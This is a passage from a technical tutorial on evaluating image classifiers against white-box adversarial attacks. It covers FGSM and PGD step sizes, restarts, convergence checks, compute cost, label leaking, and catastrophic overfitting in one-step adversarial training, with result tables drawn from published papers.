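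The remedy is to count an image as an error at ε = 16 if the attack fooled the network at 16 or at any smaller budget. This is legitimate because the smaller change is also within the larger budget, and it gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. For attacks with a fixed budget, Dong and colleagues instead use binary search to look for each image's smallest successful ε. That is faster, but with FGSM it can miss the smallest value, because success at one budget does not guarantee success at a larger one.

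Accuracy that stays flat under FGSM as ε grows is not a good measure of robustness. In Kurakin and colleagues' test of an ordinary Inception v3 on ImageNet, FGSM halved the accuracy at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then hardly changed until ε = 32, before falling almost to zero at 128. The iterative attack lowered accuracy further throughout the flat range, so damaging images existed there that FGSM did not find. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the final fall to noise so strong that even people can't recognise the images, so that fall is not a good measure of robustness either.

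FGSM also becomes less effective at larger budgets on CIFAR-10. In *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) tested a ResNet-56 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Clean | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
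| ResNet-56 | 94.4 | 50.7 | 41.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
| Vision transformer | 97.3 | 22.6 | 16.0 | 13.2 | 12.7 |

The ResNet-56's accuracy falls by about 44 percentage points over the first eight levels and by only 30 more over the next 56. The transformer's accuracy barely changes from 32 to 64 levels, where it is slightly above the 10% that guessing would give.

Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve to larger budgets until the attack succeeds on every image. For an L∞ attack, 128 levels is a natural limit, because that budget is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. If accuracy is still well above guessing at that budget, the attack has failed, so the sweep is also a useful test for gradient masking.

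For an adversarially trained network, it helps to test extra values of ε just above the one used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit network at ε = 0.3, and its accuracy under PGD fell sharply just above that value, which a test at 0.3 alone would not have shown.

Comparing networks by the whole curve instead of at a single budget can also change which one ranks first. Scionis and colleagues score each network by the area under its curve, which takes into account accuracy at every budget. The network with the best L∞ score on CIFAR-10 was third at 8/255, with 66.7% accuracy against 67.9% and 67.8% for the two above it, so its curve must lie above theirs at some other budgets. The gap at 8/255 is about a dozen of the 1,000 test images, so the ranking there is uncertain.

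A weakness of the area is that it extends to the budget at which even the best network's accuracy reaches zero. It therefore includes changes well beyond 8/255, where more of the images may no longer match their original label. Marking 8/255 on a plot of the curve lets readers judge which part matters.

### Two recent tables with mismatched budgets

Tables of attack results often leave out the budget, and readers naturally assume that it is the same in every column. In Wang and colleagues' paper it isn't. The main CIFAR-10 table has columns for FGSM, PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps and AutoAttack, and only the appendix lists the budgets. These are the results for their PGD-trained baseline, which has a clean accuracy of 70.16%:

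| Attack | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 46.06% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 40.88% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10/255 | 32.23% |
| AutoAttack | 8/255 | 36.23% |

The 100-step attack had a 25% larger budget, so the results can't separate the effect of the budget from the effect of the steps. Without the middle column, a reader might conclude that 80 extra steps lowered accuracy by almost nine points, and that plain PGD is a stronger attack than AutoAttack. The second conclusion is suspect because AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD. The same pattern appears for all eight training methods in the table. On handwritten digits, the budgets differ even more, from 16/255 for FGSM to 64/255 for AutoAttack.

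The mismatch rules out comparisons across columns, but it does not undermine the paper's main comparison, between training methods, because every method faces the same attack within a column.

Korotkova and Katrutsa's tables also mix norms, comparing FGSM under an L∞ limit with PGD and Frank-Wolfe attacks under an L1 limit at the same nominal ε. Frank-Wolfe, an optimisation method, changes only one pixel value per step under an L1 limit. At ε = 8/255, FGSM lowers the vision transformer's accuracy from 97.28% to 22.58%, while ten steps of PGD leave it at 97.28%. A reader who missed the difference in norms might conclude that PGD is useless against transformers.

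The L1 limit explains the result. A budget of 8/255 in that norm allows a total change of eight brightness levels across the whole image. FGSM may change every value by eight levels, so its total change can reach about 1.2 million levels on the transformer's input of 150,528 values. On the ResNet-56, FGSM's total can be 3,072 times as large as that of the L1 attacks. The usual L1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, about 380 times as large as 8/255. Korotkova and Katrutsa include FGSM as a familiar reference point, but the comparison doesn't show which attack is stronger at equal budgets.

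The transformer table also seems to contain a copying error, because its row for ten-step Frank-Wolfe repeats the ResNet-56 accuracies digit for digit. Every other L1 attack in the table leaves the transformer's accuracy between 97.2% and 97.3%.

Even the two FGSM rows are not directly comparable. The figure of 150,528 values corresponds to CIFAR images enlarged from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels, so each original pixel value becomes 49 values that the attacker can change separately. The largest L2 perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows rises from 1.74 to about 12.2. This extra freedom may explain some of the gap between 22.6% for the transformer and 50.7% for the ResNet-56. A fair comparison would treat the enlargement as the transformer's first layer, compute the gradient back to the 32×32 image and apply ε there.

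## Running iterative FGSM: step size, iterations and restarts

Iterative FGSM takes steps of size α, smaller than the budget ε, and clips the image after each step to keep it within that budget.

### The update

The attack starts from the clean image, x₀ = x, and repeats

x_(t+1) = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)))

Clipping keeps each pixel value between 0 and 255 and within ε of its value in the original image. If the code measured ε from the previous step's image instead, 20 steps of size 2 could change a pixel value by 40.

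The pseudocode below attacks one batch, with pixel values from 0 to 1. It includes the random starts and restarts explained further on.

```
fooled = (argmax(network(normalise(x))) != y)     # errors on clean images

for r = 1 to restarts:
    x_adv = clip(x + uniform noise in [-eps, eps], 0, 1)
    for t = 1 to steps:
        scores = network(normalise(x_adv))
        fooled = fooled or (argmax(scores) != y)
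        loss = sum of cross_entropy(scores, y)
        g = gradient of loss with respect to x_adv
        x_adv = x_adv + alpha * sign(g)
        x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - eps, x + eps)     # budget
        x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)                 # valid pixels
    fooled = fooled or (argmax(network(normalise(x_adv))) != y)

correct under attack += number of images where fooled is false
```

The code counts an image as an error if the network misclassifies it at any point, including before the attack. This is valid because every intermediate image lies within the perturbation budget, and it adds almost no computation because each step already computes the network's scores.

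The formula printed in Mądry and colleagues' paper takes the gradient at x instead of x_t. Code that followed the formula literally would repeat the same step until it reached the FGSM image and then stay there.

### Why many small steps beat one large step

Suppose the loss depends on a single pixel value and is 0 on the clean image. The loss rises by 1 for every brightness level up to a change of 3.5 and falls by 1 for every level beyond that.

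At the clean image the slope is positive, so FGSM with ε = 8 raises the pixel value by 8. This goes past the peak to a point where the loss is 3.5 − 4.5 = −1, lower than before the attack. Iterative FGSM with steps of 1 moves to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The slope at 4 is negative, so the next step goes back to 3, and the attack then alternates between 3 and 4, where the loss is 3 at both points.

Other step sizes do worse or cost more:

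- Steps of 2 alternate between changes of 2 and 4, where the loss is 2 and 3. An attack of 20 steps ends at the better point and one of 7 steps at the worse one, which is a reason to keep the best image found instead of the last.
- Steps of 0.1 get closer to the peak but need about 35 steps to reach it.
- Steps of 16, or 2ε, can only jump between the two edges of the budget, at −8 and 8. The loss is below 0 at both.

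In a real image, the slope for one pixel value also changes as the other 3,071 values change. Iterative FGSM accounts for this by recomputing the gradient at each step, which FGSM cannot do because it computes the gradient only once.

### Step size and number of steps

Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives about 3, 5, 10 and 20 steps for budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They chose this rule heuristically, to let the image reach the edge of the budget while keeping the amount of computation manageable. At ε = 8, a pixel value can take one of its ten steps in the wrong direction and still reach the edge, since nine steps one way and one the other give a net change of 8.

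Another rule sets α = ε/T for T steps. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) presents it as an alternative to clipping, since the steps cannot add up to more than ε. The drawback is that a pixel value moves the full ε only if every step goes in the same direction. With T = 10 and ε = 8, a pixel value that takes one wrong step ends at most 6.4 levels from where it started. That hardly matters against ordinary classifiers. The paper's own attack, which uses this rule with momentum, succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on each of four ordinary ImageNet networks.

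For their hardest CIFAR-10 test at ε = 8, Mądry and colleagues kept the step size of 2 from training but took 20 steps instead of seven. In 2025, Wang and colleagues still used 20 steps of size 2 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The total path is the number of steps times α, which is the furthest a pixel value could move without clipping. The last column gives the number of gradients for 10,000 test images.

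| Setting at ε = 8 | Steps | α | Total path | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 8 | 8 | 10,000 |
| α = ε/T, with T = 10 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 100,000 |
| α = 1, with 1.25ε steps | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100,000 |
| PGD, as in training | 7 | 2 | 14 | 70,000 |
| PGD, as in testing | 20 | 2 | 40 | 200,000 |

A path shorter than ε makes the attack weaker than its stated budget suggests. *RDI* (2025), a paper on a new robustness metric, tests CIFAR-10 networks with ten PGD steps of 0.0025 at a budget of 0.1, so the path is only 0.025. If the attack starts at the clean image, its results are for a budget of 0.025.

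The same mistake can make PGD look weaker than FGSM. The conference version of *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reported this result for network traffic classifiers, and reviewers questioned it. The later version keeps ten steps and varies α from 0.005 to 0.10. PGD grows stronger as α rises and overtakes FGSM at α = 0.05. The budget is 0.30, and ten steps cover 0.2 at α = 0.02 and 0.5 at α = 0.05, so PGD overtakes FGSM when ten steps first exceed the budget. The paper attributes PGD's weaker results to clipping, but clipping only stops values from going past the edge of the budget, not from reaching it.

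Once the path is several times ε, the exact step size usually matters little. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with 100 steps and five restarts at three step sizes. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five networks under attack at ε = 8. The first four use some form of adversarial training, and the last uses a variant called feature scattering.

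| Network | α = 0.8 | α = 2 | α = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 |
| CIFAR-10, extra unlabelled images | 62.01 | 61.86 | 63.15 |
| CIFAR-10, low-cost "free" training | 44.45 | 45.60 | 48.83 |
| CIFAR-100, with pre-training | 33.01 | 32.91 | 33.17 |
| CIFAR-10, feature scattering | 67.38 | 66.79 | 57.31 |

Steps of 0.8 and 2 give nearly the same accuracy on most of these networks, and steps of 16 make the attack slightly weaker. But on the feature scattering defence, steps of 16 lower accuracy by more than nine points compared with steps of 2. Croce and Hein suggest that such defences distort the loss so much that following the gradient closely no longer works, while very large steps amount to an informed random search. Testing only α = 2 would miss this drop, so a run with a much larger step is worth adding.

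### Random starts and restarts

As in a one-step attack, starting from a random point anywhere within the perturbation budget helps when the gradient at the clean image is misleading. It also lets the tester run the attack several times and get different results.

A random start requires a longer path, because a pixel value that starts at −8 must move 16 levels to reach 8. If the gradient keeps the same sign throughout, seven steps of 2 bring 87.5% of pixel values to the correct edge, ten steps of 1 bring 62.5%, and α = ε/T brings only half. The path should therefore be at least 2ε long, and 20 steps of 2 are more than enough.

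In principle, PGD starts from a random point near the clean image and the basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the clean image itself, but papers don't use the names consistently. Croce and Hein's definition of PGD allows either starting point, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) starts its standard PGD at the clean image. A report should therefore state the starting point as well as the attack's name. Restarting from the clean image is pointless if the network has no randomness, because every run is identical.

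With several restarts, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly in every run. Suppose two runs each leave 5,000 of 10,000 images correctly classified, but only 4,800 images are correct in both. The accuracy under attack is then 48%. Averaging the two runs would give 50%, a looser upper bound on robust accuracy.

How much restarts help depends on the network. Mądry and colleagues tested their PGD-trained network for handwritten digits at ε = 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale:

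| Steps | Accuracy with 1 start | Accuracy with 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Twenty starts of 40 steps lowered accuracy more than one start of 100 steps, but required eight times as many gradient computations. The benefit of restarting is smaller on CIFAR. Doldo and colleagues used 500 steps per image and compared a single run with an attack that jumped to a new random point whenever it got stuck. Across seven adversarially trained CIFAR networks, the attack with jumps lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points more than the single run.

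### Mądry's evidence that PGD finds the worst images

The loss of a deep network can have many separate peaks within the budget, so PGD might easily stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues looked for this in 2017 on networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They ran PGD 20 times on the same image from different random starting points. The loss rose in much the same way each time and levelled off after a few steps.

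They then took five images from each dataset and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each one. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The runs reached different peaks, about as far apart as random points in the budget. The loss dipped along the straight line between two peaks but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss will not find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such "first-order" attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, but thought first-order methods would rarely find them.

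Later attacks support the narrow claim about peaks better than the broad claim about robustness. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared 100 steps of PGD with 100 steps of APGD, Croce and Hein's version that sets the step size automatically, on 18 leading CIFAR networks. When both attacks used the cross-entropy loss, the accuracies differed by less than 0.4 points on every network, so the more sophisticated method found hardly any more errors.

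Changing the loss made a bigger difference. Xie and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the true class. Ordinary PGD on this loss lowered accuracy by a further 2.3 points on average on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 on CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy rises whenever the true class's probability falls, even if that probability is spread over many wrong classes. An error occurs only when one wrong class overtakes the true class, and the new loss measures the gap between them.

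On Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network, the conjecture was wrong by only three points, since Croce and Hein lowered the accuracy from the reported 47.04% to 44.04% with AutoAttack. On the feature-scattering network, APGD left an accuracy of 64.42% with cross-entropy and 37.29% with a different loss aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. Both attacks are first-order, so for this network good performance against PGD was a poor guide to performance against other gradient attacks. The narrow claim also fails for this network, because the runs with steps of 16 found many errors that smaller steps on the same loss had missed. Mądry and colleagues had studied only ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and their conjecture does not hold for defences that distort the gradient.

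### Checking for convergence

An attack has converged when more computation no longer lowers accuracy. The most direct test is to double the number of steps and check whether accuracy falls. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, going from 7 to 20 steps lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, so seven steps were too few. Doldo and colleagues attacked their seven CIFAR networks with 500 and with 1,000 steps of ε/4, and each network's two accuracies differed by at most 0.09 points, or nine images.

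A flat loss curve is weaker evidence that an attack is strong. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD at seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. Except with extremely small steps, the loss levelled off after a few iterations, but at a lower value than APGD reached. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. Running the attack with two or three step sizes and different starting points shows whether accuracy levels off at the same value each time.

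The height of the loss curve doesn't show how robust a network is. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained to recognise clothing in greyscale images. The loss flattened before the last step, but adversarially trained networks with substantially different accuracy under attack had similar average loss curves. The step at which the network first made an error separated them more clearly. A useful plot for CIFAR therefore shows accuracy after each step, counting an image as an error if it has fooled the network at any step so far.

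With a fixed step size, an exact test can also show that the attack on a single image can stop. If the perturbation returns to an earlier value, the gradient and every later step will repeat. The attack is then in a cycle, as in the one-pixel example, and stopping it won't change the result. Doldo and colleagues check for this by storing a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation. The test requires a network without randomness and an attack without momentum.

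A cycle can take many steps to appear. In one CIFAR-10 example, it began after 845 steps. A cycle proves only that continuing the same run won't produce anything new, and another start or another loss may still produce an error.

### Cost

Without early stopping, the attack computes one gradient per image for each step of each restart. For the 10,000 test images of either CIFAR dataset, 100 steps with five restarts require 5 million gradients, and 1,000 steps from one start require 10 million.

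Much of this is unnecessary, because images that fool the network usually do so early. In Doldo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR, the median was two or three steps. An attack can drop such images at once without affecting the measured accuracy, but the standard PGD code in the Foolbox, CleverHans and ART libraries runs every step regardless. Take a network with 87% clean accuracy and 45% accuracy under a 20-step attack. If the images that fool it need five steps on average, the attack takes

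4,500 × 20 + 4,200 × 5 = 111,000 gradients

instead of 200,000. The 1,300 images that the network misclassifies anyway need none.

Early stopping saves less in long attacks, because the images that never fool the network use up every step. Doldo and colleagues' 1,000-step attacks still took 3.9 to 6.2 million steps per CIFAR test set with it. Also stopping attacks that had begun to cycle removed more than 95% of those steps for four of the seven networks and 46% for a fifth. For the other two, both trained on CIFAR-100, it removed less than 2%.

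A sensible routine is to start with 20 steps of size 2, which gives a result comparable with those in other papers. The tester can then run 100 steps with five restarts on only the images on which the first run failed. If 4,500 images remain, the second run requires at most 2.25 million gradient computations.

### Comparing implementations at equal cost

Papers often compare attacks that use different amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks at their default settings. It searched for the smallest perturbation budget at which each attack succeeds. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the smallest perturbation found by any of the attacks tested.

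For L∞ attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, APGD scored 97.5%, and a version that targets several wrong classes scored 97.6%. Foolbox's BIM came next with 94.6%, just ahead of PGD from the AdvLib library, even though BIM has no random start. FGSM scored 62.9%. Plain iterative FGSM is therefore close to the best attacks when given the same compute. The score covers all perturbation sizes, so it can't be converted into a difference in accuracy at 8/255.

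The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. APGD scored 97.5% in its original code but 77.5% in ART. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of starting the attack five times at each budget instead of once, which uses up the available passes before the attack can try smaller budgets. Speed also varies, with Foolbox's BIM taking 692 seconds and AdvLib's PGD taking 282 for almost the same number of passes. Many implementations also return the last image instead of the best one.

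Such differences may explain why papers disagree on whether APGD is stronger than PGD. Doldo and colleagues report that PGD is often the stronger attack. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with extra unlabelled images, they measured 62.02% accuracy under PGD and 69.35% under APGD. Croce and Hein had measured 61.47% under APGD on the same network, also with 100 steps and five restarts. The two papers' PGD results agree to within 0.2 points, so the problem probably lies in Doldo and colleagues' APGD runs. A tester can catch this kind of error by first running the attack on a public network and checking that the accuracy matches the published result.

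## White-box results for ordinary, FGSM-trained and PGD-trained classifiers

A network's training method affects its white-box results far more than its size does. An FGSM-trained network can classify over 90% of images correctly under FGSM and none under iterative FGSM. A PGD-trained network keeps a substantial share of its accuracy under both attacks.

### Mądry's CIFAR-10 results

Mądry and colleagues trained six CIFAR-10 networks and tested them at ε = 8 on all 10,000 test images. They trained a small ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide, each separately on clean, FGSM and PGD images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The random-step attack is the R+FGSM of Tramèr and colleagues, and PGD takes steps of size 2.

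| Network | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 19.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Small, FGSM-trained | 87.4 | 90.9 | 90.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Small, PGD-trained | 79.4 | 51.7 | 55.9 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide, FGSM-trained | 90.3 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3 | 56.1 | 60.3 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

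FGSM reduces the small ordinary network's accuracy to 27.5%, and 20 steps of PGD reduce it to 0.8%. So at least 2,670 of the 2,750 images that the network still classified correctly after FGSM had another perturbation within the budget that caused an error. Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss for five images and found that it sometimes rose faster at first in the FGSM direction, but PGD always reached a higher loss by the edge of the budget. Seven steps of PGD lower accuracy almost as much as 20 here, so a short iterative attack is enough to show that an ordinary classifier isn't robust.

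Accuracy under FGSM varies a lot among ordinary classifiers. It is 32.7% for the wide network, and Korotkova and Katrutsa measured 50.7% for a ResNet-56. These differences mostly reflect how well a single step works on each network, since PGD leaves both of Mądry's ordinary networks below 5%. If an ordinary CIFAR-10 network keeps 20% accuracy under 20-step PGD at this budget, the attack code most likely has a mistake.

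The wide FGSM-trained network makes fewer errors under FGSM than on clean images, 490 compared with 970. Seven steps of PGD reduce its accuracy to zero, below the ordinary network's 4.1%. Adding a random step to FGSM hardly changes the FGSM result, so a tester can't rely on it to find this failure, even though it revealed the weakness of a similar network on ImageNet. FGSM training also lowered the wide network's clean accuracy by five percentage points.

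Mądry and colleagues criticize FGSM training only at large budgets. At smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD, so FGSM is a reasonable attack to train against.

The PGD-trained networks lose accuracy gradually as the attack gets stronger. The gap in accuracy between FGSM and 20-step PGD is 10 points for the wide PGD-trained network, 29 for the wide ordinary network and 95 for the wide FGSM-trained one. The random step makes FGSM weaker against the PGD-trained networks, as expected when the loss is nearly linear. Croce and Hein's later AutoAttack test of the wide PGD-trained network confirmed that most of the accuracy measured under PGD was real.

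Widening the PGD-trained network adds 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points under 20-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues also found that when a network has too little capacity, PGD training can fail and leave it predicting the same class for every image. On CIFAR-10, such a network scores 10% with or without an attack.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues had already found in 2016 that an Inception v3 trained on FGSM images from ImageNet classified FGSM images better than clean ones at every budget they tried. A second network, trained and tested with a step towards the least likely class, did not show this effect. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

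| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the true label | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" counts a label as leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but gets it wrong when the attack did not. The paper's explanation is that FGSM makes a simple, predictable change that depends on the true label, and the network learns to recognise this change. Label leaking disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because these produce more varied perturbations.

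Labels can leak even when attacked accuracy stays below clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the handwritten-digit network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed them because the attack caused many more errors than leaks.

Kurakin and colleagues advise using the predicted label instead of the true one in FGSM. This removes the suspicious excess of accuracy under attack over clean accuracy, but a network can still appear robust when it is not. Mądry's wide FGSM-trained network correctly classifies 9,030 of 10,000 clean images, and the two versions of FGSM are identical on those images. Under FGSM with the true label, it classifies 9,510 images correctly. At most 970 of these can be images it originally misclassified, so at least 8,540 are among the 9,030. Its accuracy under FGSM with the predicted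 label would therefore be at least 85.4%, even though PGD reduces its accuracy to zero.

Using the predicted label also works badly in adversarial training. After 90,000 training steps, an ImageNet network trained this way had 40.9% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8, hardly better than the 37.9% for a network without adversarial training. Training on steps towards the least likely class gave 76.2%, and Kurakin and colleagues recommend using either that class or a random target class. Neither method protects against iterative FGSM. At ε = 8, their network trained on least-likely-class steps had 23.5% accuracy under that attack, slightly below the ordinary network's 26.4%.

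### Label leaking without true labels in training

A network can score higher on FGSM images than on clean ones even when its training perturbations were made without the true label. This would be unexpected if the effect came from networks learning to infer the true label from the perturbation. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a mix of clean images and one-step adversarial images aimed at the least likely class, with random ε up to 16. The network scored 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% under FGSM at ε = 16, but iterative FGSM at ε = 4 reduced its accuracy to 9.2%.

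Na and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss. In a smaller network trained the same way, they compared the gradient at each clean image with the gradient at its FGSM version. Averaged over 128 test images, the correlation was slightly negative for budgets between 1 and 3. This means that moving further in the original direction lowers the loss again, possibly to below its value on the clean image. This explanation fits the 110-layer network's accuracy under FGSM, which is 86.0% at ε = 2 but 95.2% at ε = 16. Na and colleagues also found that least-likely-class images and FGSM images have similar gradients, which would explain why training on one protects against the other.

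The measured correlation is weak, and even if this explanation is right, some networks may also learn to recognise the perturbation. But this explanation accounts for a case that Kurakin's cannot easily cover.

Na and colleagues then tried several additions to one-step training. One is a penalty that keeps the network's internal representation of an attacked image close to that of the clean image. The others add one-step images made on ordinary networks, or iterative images made on a network that had already been adversarially trained. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

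| Training | Clean | FGSM, ε = 16 | Iterative FGSM, ε = 2 | Iterative FGSM, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step images only | 92.3 | 95.2 | 59.4 | 9.2 |
| With penalty | 92.3 | 91.6 | 64.1 | 20.9 |
| With one-step images from other networks | 92.3 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 21.1 |
| With iterative images | 92.3 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 33.4 |
| With penalty and one-step images from other networks | 91.3 | 54.5 | 66.8 | 38.3 |
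| With penalty and iterative images | 91.5 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 42.5 |

The network with the highest accuracy under FGSM has the lowest accuracy under iterative FGSM at both budgets, so anyone choosing by FGSM accuracy would have picked the network least robust to the iterative attack of the six. The figures in the last column are probably also too high, because iterative FGSM takes only five steps of size 1 at ε = 4. Under a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner at the same budget, the last network classified 15 of 100 images correctly.

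### How catastrophic overfitting happens

Mądry's FGSM-trained networks show the end result of what researchers now call catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training often works for a while and then fails suddenly. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, followed the loss around individual images as this happened. The process has four stages:

1. Early in training, the loss is almost linear within the budget. FGSM and PGD find similar images, and the network's accuracy is about the same under both.
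2. A few weight updates before the collapse, the loss surface starts to bend. Training lowers the loss at the clean image's FGSM version, eight levels away, but doesn't control it in between. A region of higher loss forms there, although the network still classifies images in it correctly.
3. The region grows until the network misclassifies images inside it. FGSM jumps over the region in a single step, while PGD takes smaller steps and finds it.
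4. Many FGSM images now have a lower loss than the clean images they came from, so they no longer teach the network to resist attacks. Accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy, while accuracy under PGD falls towards zero.

Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network they had trained at ε = 8 with FGSM at a range of budgets, including negative values, which move the image in the opposite direction. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2 and −6 but stayed high at 6 and −2. They call this "epsilon overfitting" because the network is robust to particular step sizes instead of the whole budget. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues had similarly noticed that networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value, so they drew a random ε for each training image.

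Running FGSM at budgets from 1 to 8, and counting every image fooled at any of them, can reveal a collapse that running it only at 8 would miss.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, timed the collapse more closely by training a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and saving the weights every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch. In three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to zero.

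Clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM both look good during the collapse, and even a short iterative attack can mislead. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of size 2 rose to 86% during this period. Those steps cover at most six levels, less than the budget, so ten steps are a safer minimum for monitoring.

Some warning signs precede the collapse. The cosine between the two attack directions dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD fell. Also, 16% of the images that initially survived PGD failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be images where the true class had the smallest lead over the highest-scoring other class.

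To find out why training doesn't repair the damage, Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, which was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but it removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. The training loss is nearly the same at both ends, so minimising it does little to move the weights back to the robust ones.

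*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after the collapse on CIFAR-10, the network had almost entirely lost the features that several classes share. The experiment shows that the collapse and the loss of these features occur together, but not which one causes the other.

### Random starts and gradient alignment

Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter showed in 2020 that starting FGSM from a random point within the perturbation budget can prevent the collapse. The training images then fall at many places around each clean image, so the network can't lower its loss just by bending the loss surface around one of them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead attribute the benefit to the shorter average perturbation.

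Also in 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a more direct remedy, gradient alignment, which penalises the bending itself. It adds a term to the training loss:

L(θ, x_adv, y) + λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)))

Here x_adv is the FGSM image, η is a random perturbation within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The added term is zero if the gradient has the same direction at both points, and it grows as the directions diverge. Keeping this term small keeps the loss close to linear, as FGSM requires. Training takes more computation, however, because it has to differentiate the gradients themselves.

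Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared these methods on the same ResNet-18 with the same 100-epoch training schedule. Their table includes a variant of the random start that draws noise from beyond the budget and does not clip the result back. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies at ε = 8, in per cent, given as the mean ± standard deviation over three runs.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
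|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2 | 42.5 | 37.3 ± 0.3 | 33 min |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7 | 48.3 | 43.1 ± 5.3 | 32 min |
| FGSM, larger noise | 78.6 | 53.1 | 47.8 ± 0.4 | 32 min |
| FGSM, gradient alignment | 79.4 | 52.9 | 48.0 ± 0.6 | 94 min |
| PGD | 82.4 | 54.2 | 50.5 ± 0.2 | 117 min |

The first row doesn't show that plain FGSM training works, because the network tested had not yet collapsed. Pan and Yao test a running average of the weights and keep the version that did best against ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images, which for plain FGSM training is one from before the collapse. Mądry's 0.0% is a better guide to what happens if training runs to the end.

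The random start improves the average, but with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, it does not appear to prevent the problem reliably. Gradient alignment is much more consistent but takes almost three times as long, which loses most of the time saved by avoiding PGD. Larger noise gives about the same accuracy as gradient alignment without the extra time, so on this evidence it is the better choice of the two.

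All the one-step methods use weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with PGD training that also uses it, which scores 50.5% in the table. The benchmark also includes PGD training without averaging, which scores 44.3% under AutoAttack. Comparing the 48.0% for gradient alignment with that lower figure would make one-step training look stronger than PGD training.

### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

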